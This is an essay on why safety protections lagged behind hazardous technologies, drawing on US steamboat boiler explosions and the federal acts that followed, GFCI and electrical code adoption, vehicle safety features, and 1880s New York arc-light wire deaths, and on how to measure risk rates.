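# Why safeguards came late: boilers, electrical wiring, the ground fault circuit interrupter, aviation and what they imply for AI

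## How long safeguards take, and how to measure the delay

Steam boilers, household electricity and passenger aircraft each killed many people before engineers, insurers and governments made them safer. The protections that people now take for granted often came decades after the machines. People debating artificial intelligence now discuss this delay, and they disagree about whether the same slow trial and error would be good enough.

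American homes show how long the delay can be. *Some History of Residential Wiring Practices in the U.S.* (Dini, 2006) dates residential electrification in the United States to December 31, 1879, when Thomas Edison lit a few houses in Menlo Park, New Jersey. The ground fault circuit interrupter, or GFCI, appeared in 1961. This switch compares the current going to an appliance with the current coming back, and cuts the power when the two differ by a few thousandths of an ampere, because the missing current may be passing through a person. The American electrical code first required it for bathroom sockets in 1975, about 95 years after Edison lit those houses. About 81 of those years passed before the device existed, and another 14 passed before the code required it.

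### Four delays

Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. A live wire within reach is a hazard. A safeguard is anything that makes a hazard less likely to cause harm. It can be a device such as the GFCI, a rule, a procedure or an inspectorate.

Four successive delays separate a hazard from its safeguard. The recognition delay runs from the first use of a technology until somebody identifies and understands the hazard. The invention delay then lasts until a workable safeguard exists, and the rule delay until a code, a law or an insurer requires it. The installation delay lasts from then until most of the equipment in use has the safeguard.

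Fitting the 95 years to this scheme takes some judgment. People knew by 1888 that electricity could kill, because New York passed a law that year to execute criminals with it, as Dini recounts. That is much less than knowing how small a current can kill, so the recognition delay for household shock is short or long depending on what "understands" means. The end of the invention delay is also uncertain. According to a retired electrical contractor's forum post, *History of GFCI requirements in the NEC*, the GFCI was sold as a separate unit in 1962, in circuit breakers from about 1968 and in ordinary wall sockets only from 1972. If "workable" means that an electrician could easily install it in a bathroom wall, the rule delay was nearer to 3 years than to 14.

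A rule delay in the United States has no single end date, because states adopt the National Electrical Code (NEC) at their own pace. The NEC is a model code, a set of technical rules that a private body writes and that binds only where a government adopts it. Insurance, electrical and architectural organizations first issued it in 1897, according to IEEE's *National electric code*, and new editions now come out every three years. EC&M's *Wisconsin Adopts 2023 National Electrical Code* (2026) reported that Wisconsin moved from the 2017 edition to the 2023 edition in September 2026, after six states had already adopted the 2026 edition.

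Once adopted, a code requirement for ground fault circuit interrupters (GFCIs) typically applies only to new construction and major renovations, according to *What Is a GFCI?*, a fact sheet from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission. A bathroom wired in 1974 could therefore go without one until someone rebuilt it.

Cars give a better measurement of this last wait, because every car has a registration. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to check a skid, appeared in model year 1995, and the United States required it on new light vehicles from September 2011. Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) puts the year in which 95% of registered vehicles will have it available at 2034. That makes 16 years from the first cars to the rule and another 23 from the rule to a nearly complete fleet. (On the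 looser standard of "most" vehicles the wait is already over: the figure had reached 80% by 2023, although it includes cars on which the feature was an option that the buyer may have declined.)

Automatic emergency braking for frontal crashes appeared in 2006 and spread with the help of a voluntary commitment by manufacturers. The Highway Loss Data Institute predicts that 95% of vehicles will have it in 2045, 39 years after its introduction. The interval is the same for stability control, although that spread by a different route. The two forecasts are not quite comparable because the one for braking excludes systems offered as options that buyers declined, but their similarity suggests that the pace depends largely on how long old cars stay in use. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council.

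Any one of the four delays can make the total long. For stability control, most of the delay was in installation. For household shock, most of it came before there was a device to require. For X-rays, the delay began with recognition, because early users felt nothing as the rays passed through them and had no reason to suspect an injury. Shortening one delay does little to shorten the others. More research would not have replaced old cars, and a law passed in 1920 could not have put GFCIs, which had not been invented, into bathrooms.

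An organization can learn of a hazard before it kills anyone by collecting reports of near misses, provided that people report them. The University of Utah's *A near miss* defines a near miss as an unplanned event that caused no injury or damage but could have, a definition it takes from the federal workplace safety regulator and the National Safety Council.

### Deaths and the amount of use

The obvious way to judge whether a technology is getting safer is to count the dead each year. The count misleads, because it is a product of two things:

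deaths = number of uses × risk of death per use

Suppose the people of a country make 1 million journeys a year in a new kind of vehicle, and 100 of them die, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per journey. A generation later, they make 10 million journeys a year at a risk of 1 in 50,000, and 200 die. Annual deaths have doubled even though each journey is five times safer. With ten times as many journeys, the risk per journey would have to fall by more than nine tenths for deaths to fall.

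American roads followed this pattern for half a century. Crashes killed 13,253 people in 1921 and 55,600 in 1972, the highest toll in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). Deaths rose about fourfold while the distance driven grew almost 23-fold, so deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles fell from 24.08 to 4.41, again by about four fifths.

Dividing by use solves the problem only if one knows what to divide by. Between 1961 and 1972 the same agency's series gives four different accounts of the same roads:

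| US road deaths | 1961 | 1972 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 36,285 | 55,600 | +53% |
| Per 100,000 licensed drivers | 40.89 | 46.95 | +15% |
| Per 100,000 registered vehicles | 47.77 | 46.80 | −2% |
| Per 100 million vehicle-miles | 4.92 | 4.41 | −10% |

Each mile became a little safer, but the distance driven per licensed driver rose by about 28%, which more than offset the gain. The last line shows whether cars and roads improved, and the second shows whether driving took a larger toll on drivers. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Evaluating Safety and Health Impacts* argues that road safety programs look successful per unit of travel but less so per person, and that measuring by distance leaves out the option of travelling less.

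### Which measure suits which technology

Deaths per head of population is a suitable measure for a hazard that nearly everyone lives with and whose uses nobody counts, such as house wiring. The measure fails for activities that few people take part in. *Motor Vehicle Occupant Fatality Risk Based on Person-Time Exposed* (Morris, 2015), a report for the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics, cites a government web page that listed motor vehicles as 13 times as risky as motorcycles. The page had divided both death tolls by the whole population, most of whom never ride a motorcycle. Dividing by hours spent on the road makes motorcycles the riskier of the two.

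The natural unit for measuring the risk of flying is the trip. According to *Airline Safety*, a lecture by the MIT researcher Arnold Barnett (2018), the length and duration of a flight have almost nothing to do with the chance of dying on it, and Morris notes that crash risk is greatest during takeoffs and landings. A rate per mile would make a 5,000-mile flight look about 17 times safer than a 300-mile flight that carries the same risk.

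Risk "per trip" can mean per flight or per passenger boarding. Barnett measured it per flight for decades because he reasoned that an airliner flying into a mountain reveals the same failure whether it carries 150 people or 50. He therefore weighted each crash by the share of people aboard who died. He later switched to risk per boarding. In 2008–17, flights with fatalities carried an average of 62 passengers, compared with 102 on all scheduled flights, so the risk per flight overstated the risk to a typical passenger.

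Deaths per mile suit road travel better, because a driver meets new junctions and new traffic with every mile. But the measure can make faster driving look safer. Morris compares a car doing 50 miles an hour with one doing 100. The faster car comes out safer per mile unless an hour in it is at least twice as dangerous, because it covers twice the distance in that hour. He concludes that analysts should divide by the time people spend exposed, for every mode of transport. That seems right for comparing drivers. For aircraft it conflicts with Barnett's finding about duration, since hours of low-risk cruising would dilute the danger of takeoff and landing. Neither unit suits every comparison, and the sensible choice is the one with which the risk grows.

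For boilers, which make no trips and endanger anyone nearby, the useful measure is deaths or explosions per device in service. We can also use the number of devices to work out how far a safeguard has spread. The measure ignores how heavily each device is used, so a boiler fired day and night counts the same as one that heats a chapel on Sundays.

Historians often can't use the better denominator because nobody recorded it at the time. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 1923 as the first year with an estimate of the miles Americans drove. The Federal Highway Administration publishes mileage back to 1900, so its figures before 1923 are presumably reconstructions. They show deaths per mile roughly doubling between 1904 and 1909, but that may be due to the mileage estimates as much as to any real change in danger. Even for 1923, the Council reports 18.65 deaths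 per 100 million miles and the agency reports 21.02.

Modern safety records also lack a common denominator. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Develop common denominators for safety measures* found one federal program counting boating deaths with no denominator, another dividing road deaths by vehicle-miles, and a third dividing fatal airline accidents by flight hours. The Bureau judged comparison across them unworkable. Ranking boilers, wiring and aircraft by danger would be even less reliable, so it is safer to compare each technology with its own past.

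### Selected cases and uncertain causes

Even a good rate, tracked over a long period, does not correct for how the technologies were chosen. Boilers, wiring and aircraft have a large literature because they killed people. Technologies that turned out harmless, or whose makers fitted the safeguard before the first accident, have no record of falling deaths to study and are forgotten. Examining three deadly technologies whose safeguards came late can therefore show something about how delays arise, but not how often new technologies prove deadly or how often protection comes in time.

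Rare disasters distort estimates of safety in a similar way, because a single year of them reveals little about the underlying risk. Malaysia Airlines lost two jets with everyone aboard in 2014. Barnett (2015), in *World Airline Safety*, asked why anyone should then consider the country especially dangerous, when nobody had considered it especially safe for having no passenger deaths from 2000 to 2007. He compared Malaysian carriers from 2000 to 2014 with those of the group of industrializing countries in which he places Malaysia, and got a p-value of 22%. This means that carriers with exactly the group's average risk would show a gap at least that wide 22% of the time. With so few crashes, the test could easily miss a real difference, so it does not prove that Malaysian carriers were as safe as the rest.

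It is also hard to tell how much of a fall in deaths a safeguard caused. The Electrical Safety Foundation International's *Download the GFCI Code Book* reports that American electrocutions fell from an average of 1,101 a year in 1971–80 to 246 a year in 2011–20, and credits the GFCI with saving thousands of lives. The device probably did save a great many, since it interrupts the current that kills. But safer appliances and sockets at home cannot explain the whole drop of 855 deaths a year, because only 491 of the 1,101 yearly deaths in the 1970s involved consumer products. At least 364 of the deaths avoided each year must have been elsewhere, perhaps in workplaces, where some GFCIs were also in use.

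Dini describes two other changes in home wiring that could also have reduced deaths. During the 1950s, plastic insulation began to replace rubber, which turned brittle and cracked with age. The 1962 code then required a grounding conductor in all branch circuits, which gives stray current from a faulty appliance a path to earth other than through the person holding it. Both changes spread through the housing stock over much the same decades as the GFCI, so their effects cannot be separated using a national death total. Comparing otherwise similar houses wired just before and just after a requirement took effect, or states that adopted the same edition of the code in different years, would better estimate the requirement's effect.

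## Steam boilers, 1800s to 1915

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam to drive an engine. James Watt's firm, which made the leading engines of the late 18th century, kept the pressure between 5 and 15 pounds per square inch (psi) because Watt thought stronger steam was too dangerous. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States designed high-pressure engines, which were meant to produce more power at lower cost. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson tells this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an essay from the early 1990s reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

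Steamboats were the first large market for these engines. The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat killed crewmen of the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio, in June 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people from then until 1848. The historian Louis Hunter later put the deaths at about 3,270.

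### Why boilers exploded

Water boils at 212°F at atmospheric pressure, and its boiling point rises with pressure. At 110 psi, the most that federal law allowed on passenger steamboats after 1852, it boils at about 344°F. If the boiler's shell tears, the pressure drops at once, leaving the water about 130 degrees above its new boiling point. About a seventh of it flashes into steam, which takes up roughly 200 times the volume of the original water. The steam already in the boiler would expand less than tenfold, so the hot water does most of the damage.

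The pull on the metal of a cylindrical boiler follows a simple formula:

tension = pressure × radius ÷ thickness

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the typical boiler on the Mississippi and its tributaries as a cylinder 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch wrought iron. At a steam pressure of 110 psi, the tension in the iron is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or about 9,200 psi. Sound wrought iron can take several times as much. But corrosion that halves the thickness doubles the tension, and plate that is badly made or weakened by a line of rivet holes fails at a lower tension.

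Low water was another danger. Water cools the iron that the fire heats, so when the level fell too far, the exposed metal overheated and weakened. The great majority of steamboat explosions happened at or near docks. Langlois and colleagues attribute this to the pump that fed the boiler, which ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat stopped, while the crew kept the fire burning to have steam ready for departure. A separately driven pump, which rivermen called the "doctor", solved this problem and came into wide use shortly before 1852.

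Boilers had safety valves, which let steam out when the pressure rose too high. Crews could tie the valves down or overload them, and owners who wanted more work from an engine had a financial reason to allow it. Even an untouched valve could not protect a boiler so corroded or overheated that it burst at its normal pressure.

### What engineers believed, and what the Franklin Institute found

Rivermen knew that boilers low on water were more likely to explode, but few understood why. One theory was that the boiler split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Another was that fresh water flashed into steam at enormous pressure when it entered a boiler full of very hot steam. Many western steamboat men thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler.

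In February 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor blew up at Memphis, killing perhaps 60 people. The Treasury then agreed to pay the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, for experiments expected to cost about $1,500. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. The Institute's researchers built a small glass boiler, so they could compare the water level shown on its gauge with the true level, and a larger iron one. They burst other boilers in an abandoned quarry.

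The experiments disproved all three theories. The water did not decompose, a gradual rise in pressure could burst a boiler, and adding water to very hot steam lowered the pressure. The researchers also found a fault in the soft alloy plugs that French law already required on steamboats as a safeguard. The plugs were meant to melt when the boiler grew too hot, but steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the alloy, which made the plugs less reliable.

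The Institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on boiler materials in 1837. Outside the Institute's own journal, only 500 copies of the study were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Patent Office published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. Researchers took 20 years after the explosion on the Washington to understand the hazard, and their explanation took another 13 to reach a wide readership. *Boiler Explosions*, an online collection on the history of heating, includes an article against the theory of "explosive electricity" that a trade magazine ran as late as March 1872.

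### The case against federal rules

Some useful rules were possible before the science was understood. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended that every steamboat carry two safety valves, one of them locked against tampering, and that builders test boilers much as gunmakers tested barrels. The state legislature ignored the panel, and Congress did not require a locked valve and a pressure test until 1852.

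Many opponents of federal rules said that the Constitution protected private property and gave Congress only limited power over commerce. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student's paper, ranks this objection as the most serious obstacle to the laws. Steamboat owners told the Treasury's investigators that explosions were not the government's concern. Many engineers thought the economic gains from steam were worth the risk. Senator Thomas Hart Benton said that nearly all masters and owners were men of the highest integrity. He added that he had traveled widely without an accident and always asked whether the machinery was in good order before he boarded.

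Benton's experience proves little, since passengers who asked the same question and died could not tell the Senate about it. The better argument was that an explosion destroyed the owner's boat, which gave him a reason to prevent it. The figures that Langlois and colleagues assembled lend this some support. During the 1840s, before any effective federal rule, explosions killed about 8 people per 100 million person-miles on the western rivers. American road deaths in the mid-1920s ran at about 18 per 100 million vehicle-miles. (The comparison is rough, because a car may carry several people and because the steamboat figure leaves out fires and collisions with sunken trees.)

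Steamboat owners had too little reason to spend money on preventing boiler explosions, because they bore only part of the harm. An owner lost his boat and cargo, but the families of passengers who were killed rarely sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

### The acts of 1838 and 1852

On April 25, 1838, the steamboat Moselle exploded at Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues give 151 deaths, while Invention & Technology's estimate of more than 300 passengers and 117 survivors implies more than 180. Congress passed its first steamboat safety act that year and a much stronger one in 1852.

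| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's pay | $5 per inspection, from the owner | From the federal government |
| Boiler test | Twice a year, with no criteria | Yearly, with water at 1.5 times working pressure |
| Inspector's powers | Almost no means to stop an unsafe boat | Could order changes at any time |
| Engineers | No licensing | Federal license |
| Equipment and materials | No effective standard | Locked safety valve, adequate water supply, iron stamped by quality |
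| After an explosion | The explosion counted as evidence of negligence | Congress dropped this rule at owners' urging |

The 1838 inspector's only income was fees from the owners he was supposed to judge, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. An honest inspector could do little better, because looking at a boiler does not show how much pressure it will bear. The 1852 test did show this, because the inspector filled the boiler with cold water and pumped up the pressure. Cold water stores very little energy under pressure, so a weak boiler would leak or crack without exploding.

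The new inspectors also promoted the Evans safety guard, which apparently did not work well. It used a fusible alloy to warn of an overheated boiler, and the Treasury had put it on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. Steamboat engineers called it "humbug" and resented losing control over their machinery. Their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s (Bernhardt 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*).

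Deaths still fell sharply, from about 150 a year on the western rivers in 1845–52 to about 70 a year in 1853–60, although traffic was about 70% heavier in the later period. The death figures are Langlois and colleagues' yearly death rates multiplied by their traffic estimates.

Langlois and colleagues show that the risk had been falling all along. Their yearly rates average about 27 deaths per 100 million person-miles in 1825–37, 9 in 1839–52 and 3 in 1853–60. The first drop came mostly without effective regulation, and they found no significant effect of the 1838 act. They quote and dispute the historian John Burke, whose *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) described a country that slowly lost faith in the self-interest of entrepreneurs as public outcry and scientific advice pushed Congress to act.

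They did find one for the 1852 act. They projected the earlier trend forward, and the actual explosion rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 and 42% below it in 1860. On the projected trend, the rivers would still have been less safe in 1860 than they actually were in 1853. The estimate may overstate the act's effect, because doctor pumps, better gauges and the 1849 report arrived at about the same time. It is still good evidence that the act saved lives sooner than gradual improvement would have.

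Disasters continued after the act. In 1865 the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi with a death toll that "probably exceeded that of the Titanic", according to an article quoted in *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*, a mariners' forum thread. The act also left boats that carried no passengers under the old inspection system for years. A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* says the drafters left out some vessels because they doubted the bill could pass over the opposition of "Mr. Vanderbilt and others".

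### Boilers on land and the insurer's interest

The largest gap in safeguards was on land. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* (1869) estimated that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and judged the states' supervision of land boilers almost worthless.

Insurers began to provide some of the missing safeguards. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an early actuarial paper, recounts that in Britain a company founded in 1859 was the first to add an insurance policy to its boiler inspections. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought this combination to the United States in 1866. Fire insurers later took an interest in electric wiring for similar reasons.

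Suppose, as a made-up example, that an insurer covers 10,000 boilers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of exploding in a year, and pays $10,000 per explosion. It can expect $100,000 in claims a year. If yearly inspections cost $5 a boiler and cut the risk to 1 in 4,000, the insurer spends $50,000 to save $75,000 in claims, so it has an incentive to inspect. The inspector of 1838 also received $5 per inspection, but he lost nothing when a boiler he had passed exploded.

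This incentive covers only losses the insurer must pay for, and only boilers whose owners buy a policy. The courts extended it somewhat. In *Bradley and Wife v. Hartford Steam-Boiler Inspection & Ins. Co* (1883), a case about an explosion that killed a child, the federal Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ruled that a company whose certificates the city accepted was liable for damage resulting from a negligent inspection and a false certificate.

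Explosions remained common. Hartford recorded 170 in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people, according to *Scientific American*'s "Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere" (1881). Sawmills and other woodworking mills had the most explosions of any class of business. *Steam*, an 1889 book by the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, gives 198 explosions for 1887. Without a count of boilers in use, these figures cannot show whether the average boiler was becoming safer.

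Boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain in 1905, compared with 383 in the United States, according to Leveson, who credits the high standards that Britain enforced late in the 19th century. Population explains little of the gap, since the United States had only about twice as many people. But 1905 was an unusually bad year in the United States. *List of boiler explosions*, a copy of a Wikipedia page, records 58 deaths in a shoe factory explosion in Brockton, Massachusetts, in March and 66 in an explosion on the warship USS Bennington in July. If the total of 383 includes both, they account for almost a third of it.

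The Brockton boiler failed at a lap seam, where the edges of the rolled plate overlapped. Such a shell is not perfectly round, so it flexes at the seam whenever the pressure changes, and a crack can grow for years between the overlapping plates, where inspectors can't see it. More frequent inspections could easily have missed such a crack, but a rule about how to build boilers and when to retire them could deal with it. John Bowditch, a museum curator of industry, notes that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code bars lap-seam boilers over 20 years old from high-pressure service.

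Massachusetts had put boiler rules into law by 1908, according to the trade magazine Design World. The rules did not stop explosions at once. In December 1910, a boiler explosion at an ice company near Pittsfield killed 17 people, according to US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*.

ASME dates its first Boiler Code, a model code for the whole country, to 1914, 98 years after the explosion on the Washington. According to ASME's history, *The True Harnessing of Steam*, several railroad managers wanted separate inspection rules. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of spreading propaganda for state control of design and of trying to sabotage his company.

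### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson wrote her essay because engineers were beginning to let computers control dangerous machines. She argues that software engineers were repeating the boiler makers' mistakes. Software methods lagged behind hardware, just as boiler design had lagged behind engine design. Engineers had added safety valves and fusible plugs without understanding why boilers failed. Similarly, some programmers tried to guard against errors by having separate teams write versions of the same program, then choosing each answer by a vote among the versions. This works only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had cast doubt on that.

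She also objects to blaming operators. Owners and crews took most of the blame for boiler explosions and designers took very little, even though the designers had wrongly assumed that trained, careful people would run their machines. Her modern example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose maker replaced the usual hardware safety locks with software. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, before the company restored hardware protection.

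Her history of boilers relies on accident counts, but rates would have been better evidence. She writes that the valves and plugs did not solve the problem because explosions kept increasing, yet explosions per mile traveled were falling on the western rivers. Trial and error was slowly working there, though thousands of people died in the process. Her main argument still holds, because the Franklin Institute's experiments corrected in a few years several errors that had persisted through two decades of explosions. She adds that trial and error is less acceptable for computers that control systems in which even a few accidents could be disastrous.

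Leveson prefers making a dangerous technology safer to holding it back. Watt tried to hold back high-pressure steam, but he only delayed it somewhat in Britain. Leveson favors the example of Elihu Thomson, an electrical inventor of the 1880s. He considered high-voltage current too dangerous in its existing form, but he worked on safety devices for it and argued that the companies with the best ones would gain a commercial advantage.

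## Electric light and house wiring, 1879 to 1940

The high-voltage current that worried Thomson came to American cities with the arc lamp, which makes an intense light by driving current across a gap between two carbon rods. Arc lamps suited streets and factory yards better than rooms. In December 1880 the Brush Electric Company lit two miles of Broadway in New York with a 3,500-volt system. Edison designed his incandescent lamps for indoor use, and the New York company he established in 1882 supplied them at 110 volts.

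Touching a street wire at several thousand volts could kill. Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire or a body. Indoors, the main worry was fire, because even a low-voltage system can deliver enough current to melt metal. In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, an article of November 1889, Edison described a fault in his company's 110-volt conductors under the corner of William and Wall Streets that melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones for three or four feet around.

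### Live wires over the streets

Arc lighting needed high voltage because companies strung the lamps one after another on a single loop of wire. Each lamp required about 50 volts, so a loop of 40 lamps required 2,000. Edison calculated that splitting the 40 lamps into four loops of ten would reduce the voltage to 500 per loop but require two and a half times as much copper.

Current flows only around a complete path, so a person could sometimes touch a live wire and survive. Harold Brown, a New York electrical engineer who campaigned against high-voltage lighting, explained in *Letter from Harold P Brown to New York Post* how worn insulation or heavy rain completed the path. Current could leak into the ground where the insulation failed. Anyone who stood on the ground and touched the wire somewhere else then completed a second path, and the shock depended on how many lamps lay between him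 and the leak. At 50 volts a lamp, two lamps would put 100 volts across his body and 30 lamps would put 1,500.

Electric wires often leaked current. One electrician thought the insulation on New York's power lines protected about as well as a rag covered in molasses, and the weather was wearing it away. By the end of 1887, lighting wires carrying up to 6,000 volts ran over Manhattan's streets among telegraph, telephone and burglar-alarm wires. About a third of all the wires belonged to companies that had failed, and nobody maintained them. An abandoned wire that sagged onto a power line could make a harmless telegraph wire deadly many blocks away.

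Unlike Chicago and most European cities, New York did not require companies to bury high-voltage lines. A blizzard in March 1888 tore down many of the city's wires and strengthened the case for burial, but Western Union, the telegraph company, obtained an injunction against it. The United States Illuminating Company, which ran arc lights, fought a bill that would have given companies 90 days to move their lines, and claimed that its own were perfectly safe. That spring a broken telegraph wire carrying current from one of the company's lines killed a 15-year-old boy. A clerk and a lineman for the Brush company died within the next few weeks.

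By the autumn of 1889, Mayor Hugh Grant had stopped believing the companies. On October 10, the New York Sun's *Mayor Grant Right* reported his view that nobody could insulate the wires well enough to make them safe. The next day John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, was working among telegraph wires at the corner of Chambers and Centre Streets, near the city's government offices. He took hold of a wire that had touched a high-voltage line far away. The current entered his right hand and left through his steel-studded boot. His body hung in the wires, sparking and burning, for most of an hour while thousands of people watched, including many of the city's aldermen.

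Three days later Grant ordered the high-voltage arc lights off, and more than a thousand lamps went dark (Jonnes, 2004, *New York City's First Blackout*). The companies won an injunction that barred the city from immediately cutting down their wires. While the case went on, a telephone wire that had picked up lighting current fell across the streetcar track on Fourth Avenue and burned a horse to death, according to the Ann Arbor Register's *The Deadly Wires*. The driver and a police sergeant looking for the wire also got shocks.

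A court upheld the order in December, and the city cut the lines down. Many streets stayed dark for the rest of the winter because officials had done little to build the underground conduits needed to replace the poles. Nine years had passed since the first arc lights on Broadway. The delay came from the companies' lawsuits and from a city government that had not prepared. Little of that time went into discovering the hazard or inventing a remedy, since newspapers had reported a death at a Buffalo generating station in 1881 and other cities were already burying their wires.

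### How many people the wires killed

The best available count of deaths from electric lighting comes from a partisan, Harold P. Brown. *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison*, dated October 22, 1889, lists 10 deaths in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. Brown had collected the cases from newspapers and correspondents, and he thought he had found little more than half of them because companies hushed accidents up. If he was right, about 80 people died in 1888. In October 1889 the Worcester Spy, a Massachusetts newspaper, printed an estimate of two or three deaths a week, or 100 to 150 a year. Edison wrote of "nearly one hundred deaths" on record, which is close to the sum of Brown's yearly totals and his latest cases and may well be based on them.

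Brown enclosed the names or occupations of 18 victims and dated 15 of the cases to July through October 1889. Six of those 15 died in New York City within about five weeks. Most of the victims were linemen or other employees of electric and telephone companies, but at least five were not: two clerks, two fruit dealers and a child.

Brown argued that alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, had greatly increased the death rate. But he had only a count of deaths, with no measure of how much alternating current was in use. George Westinghouse's company opened its first commercial alternating-current system in late 1886 and had 68 power stations by the end of 1887. Deaths about quadrupled between 1886 and 1888, but use had grown quickly too, so the risk per station or per mile of wire could have risen or fallen. Newspapers also began to look for such deaths in the spring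 of 1888, which would have lengthened Brown's list even if the danger had not changed.

His death totals were more reliable than his claims about which systems had caused the deaths. In 1888 he claimed that Westinghouse systems had killed 30 people, but the magazine *Electrical Engineer* investigated and could trace at most two deaths to them. Westinghouse himself made a poor comparison between 87 deaths in one year from streetcars and gas lighting and 5 accidental electrocutions, since far more people rode streetcars and burned gas than worked near high-voltage wires. There is no reliable series of electrical deaths for the 1880s, and no reliable death rate.

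### The case against alternating current

Edison had a commercial reason to blame alternating current. His company sold low-voltage direct current and was losing contracts to Westinghouse. In 1888 he lent Brown his laboratory for experiments on animals. In a public demonstration that July, a dog survived shocks of up to 1,000 volts of direct current and then died from 330 volts of alternating current. Critics objected that the earlier shocks had weakened it, so Brown killed three more dogs with about 300 volts of alternating current alone. In August 1889 the *New York Sun* published letters stolen from Brown's office, which showed that Edison's company had given Brown $5,000 to buy Westinghouse generators for New York's first electric chair.

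Feeks's death gave Edison a large audience. Clarke, a newspaperman who had seen Feeks die, wrote to Edison that day that the accident made Edison's views "most opportune" (*Letter from Joseph Ignatius Constantine Clarke, New York Journal*). *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to North American Review, Lloyd Stephens Bryce* quotes the telegrams in which Bryce, the magazine's editor, asked Edison for 300 or 400 words on how to avoid the danger. Bryce wanted them within days, before the public forgot the circumstances. Edison's article ran to ten pages.

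In it he opposed burying the wires. He argued that no known insulation would hold a high-voltage current for long, and that a leak underground would spread to the telephone and low-voltage wires in the same conduit and so into people's homes. He compared burying the wires to putting a nitroglycerine factory underground to make it safe. He wanted the city to treat electricity as it treated steam, by limiting the pressure and inspecting the equipment. He proposed a limit of 600 or 700 volts for direct current and would have liked to prohibit alternating current altogether.

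Some of this was sound. Insulation did decay, and alternating current did seem deadlier than direct current at the same voltage. Edison cited the French scientist d'Arsonval, who killed animals with alternating current at a little over 120 volts. D'Arsonval could kill them with direct current from a 420-volt battery only by interrupting it repeatedly. Edison suspected that the danger grew with the swing in voltage. A 2,000-volt alternating current swings through 4,000 volts, from 2,000 in one direction to 2,000 in the other, while the direct current from an arc-light generator of the same voltage varied by about 300 volts.

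A ban would still have missed part of the hazard. Brown himself blamed alternating current for only 10 of the 15 deaths he dated to the second half of 1889, and was unsure about an eleventh. Edison's limit on direct current would have covered some of the others. But his two limits together would have taken away the main advantage of high voltage, which follows from two formulas:

power delivered = voltage × current

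heat lost in the wire = current² × resistance

A tenth of the current delivers the same power at ten times the voltage. The wire then loses a hundredth as much heat, or the company can use a hundredth as much copper for the same loss. Edison's 110-volt stations could supply customers only within about a mile, while alternating-current circuits reached up to seven miles. Edison thought the higher voltage saved only copper and city land, but in small towns that saving could determine whether anyone had electric light.

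A transformer, which works only with changing current, allowed high voltage in the street to be lowered before it reached the lamps in a house. The first American demonstration, in Massachusetts in 1886, reduced 500 volts to 100, slightly below the voltage of Edison's system. The remaining risk was that a transformer might fail and let the full voltage through. Because of this risk, Thomson kept his company from selling alternating current for homes until it had a safer transformer.

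Edison's proposal came close to becoming policy. The New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It* reported on October 16 that the president of the Board of Health agreed with him that an ordinance should limit the current. Brown wrote to Edison on November 7 that the Health Department had recommended a limit of 260 volts for alternating current, which would have made alternating current nearly useless for long-distance transmission. The city chose to bury the wires instead, and by 1892 Edison's old company had merged into General Electric, which also sold alternating current.

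Gas companies, which were losing customers to electric light, also used the deaths from electricity to urge people to return to gas, though gas lamps apparently caused more fires and deaths than electric ones. Some New Yorkers grew so frightened of electricity that they refused to have doorbell wires in their homes.

### How house wiring fails

Knob-and-tube was the earliest common system of house wiring. As Dini describes it, electricians ran the two wires of a circuit separately, at least two and a half inches apart where they were exposed. Porcelain knobs nailed to the timber held the wires clear of it, and porcelain tubes lined the holes where wires passed through walls and floors. Air insulated and cooled the wires. The system worked well while the porcelain was whole and the wires stayed dry, but damp or rubbing could let current leak between the wires and start an arc, a continuous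 spark hot enough to set wood on fire.

The wires also had a rubber coating. Manufacturers cured the rubber with sulfur, which corroded copper, so they had to plate the copper with tin first. The rubber was soft when new, and a cotton braid protected it. As the rubber aged and cracked, it exposed metal that had been covered at installation.

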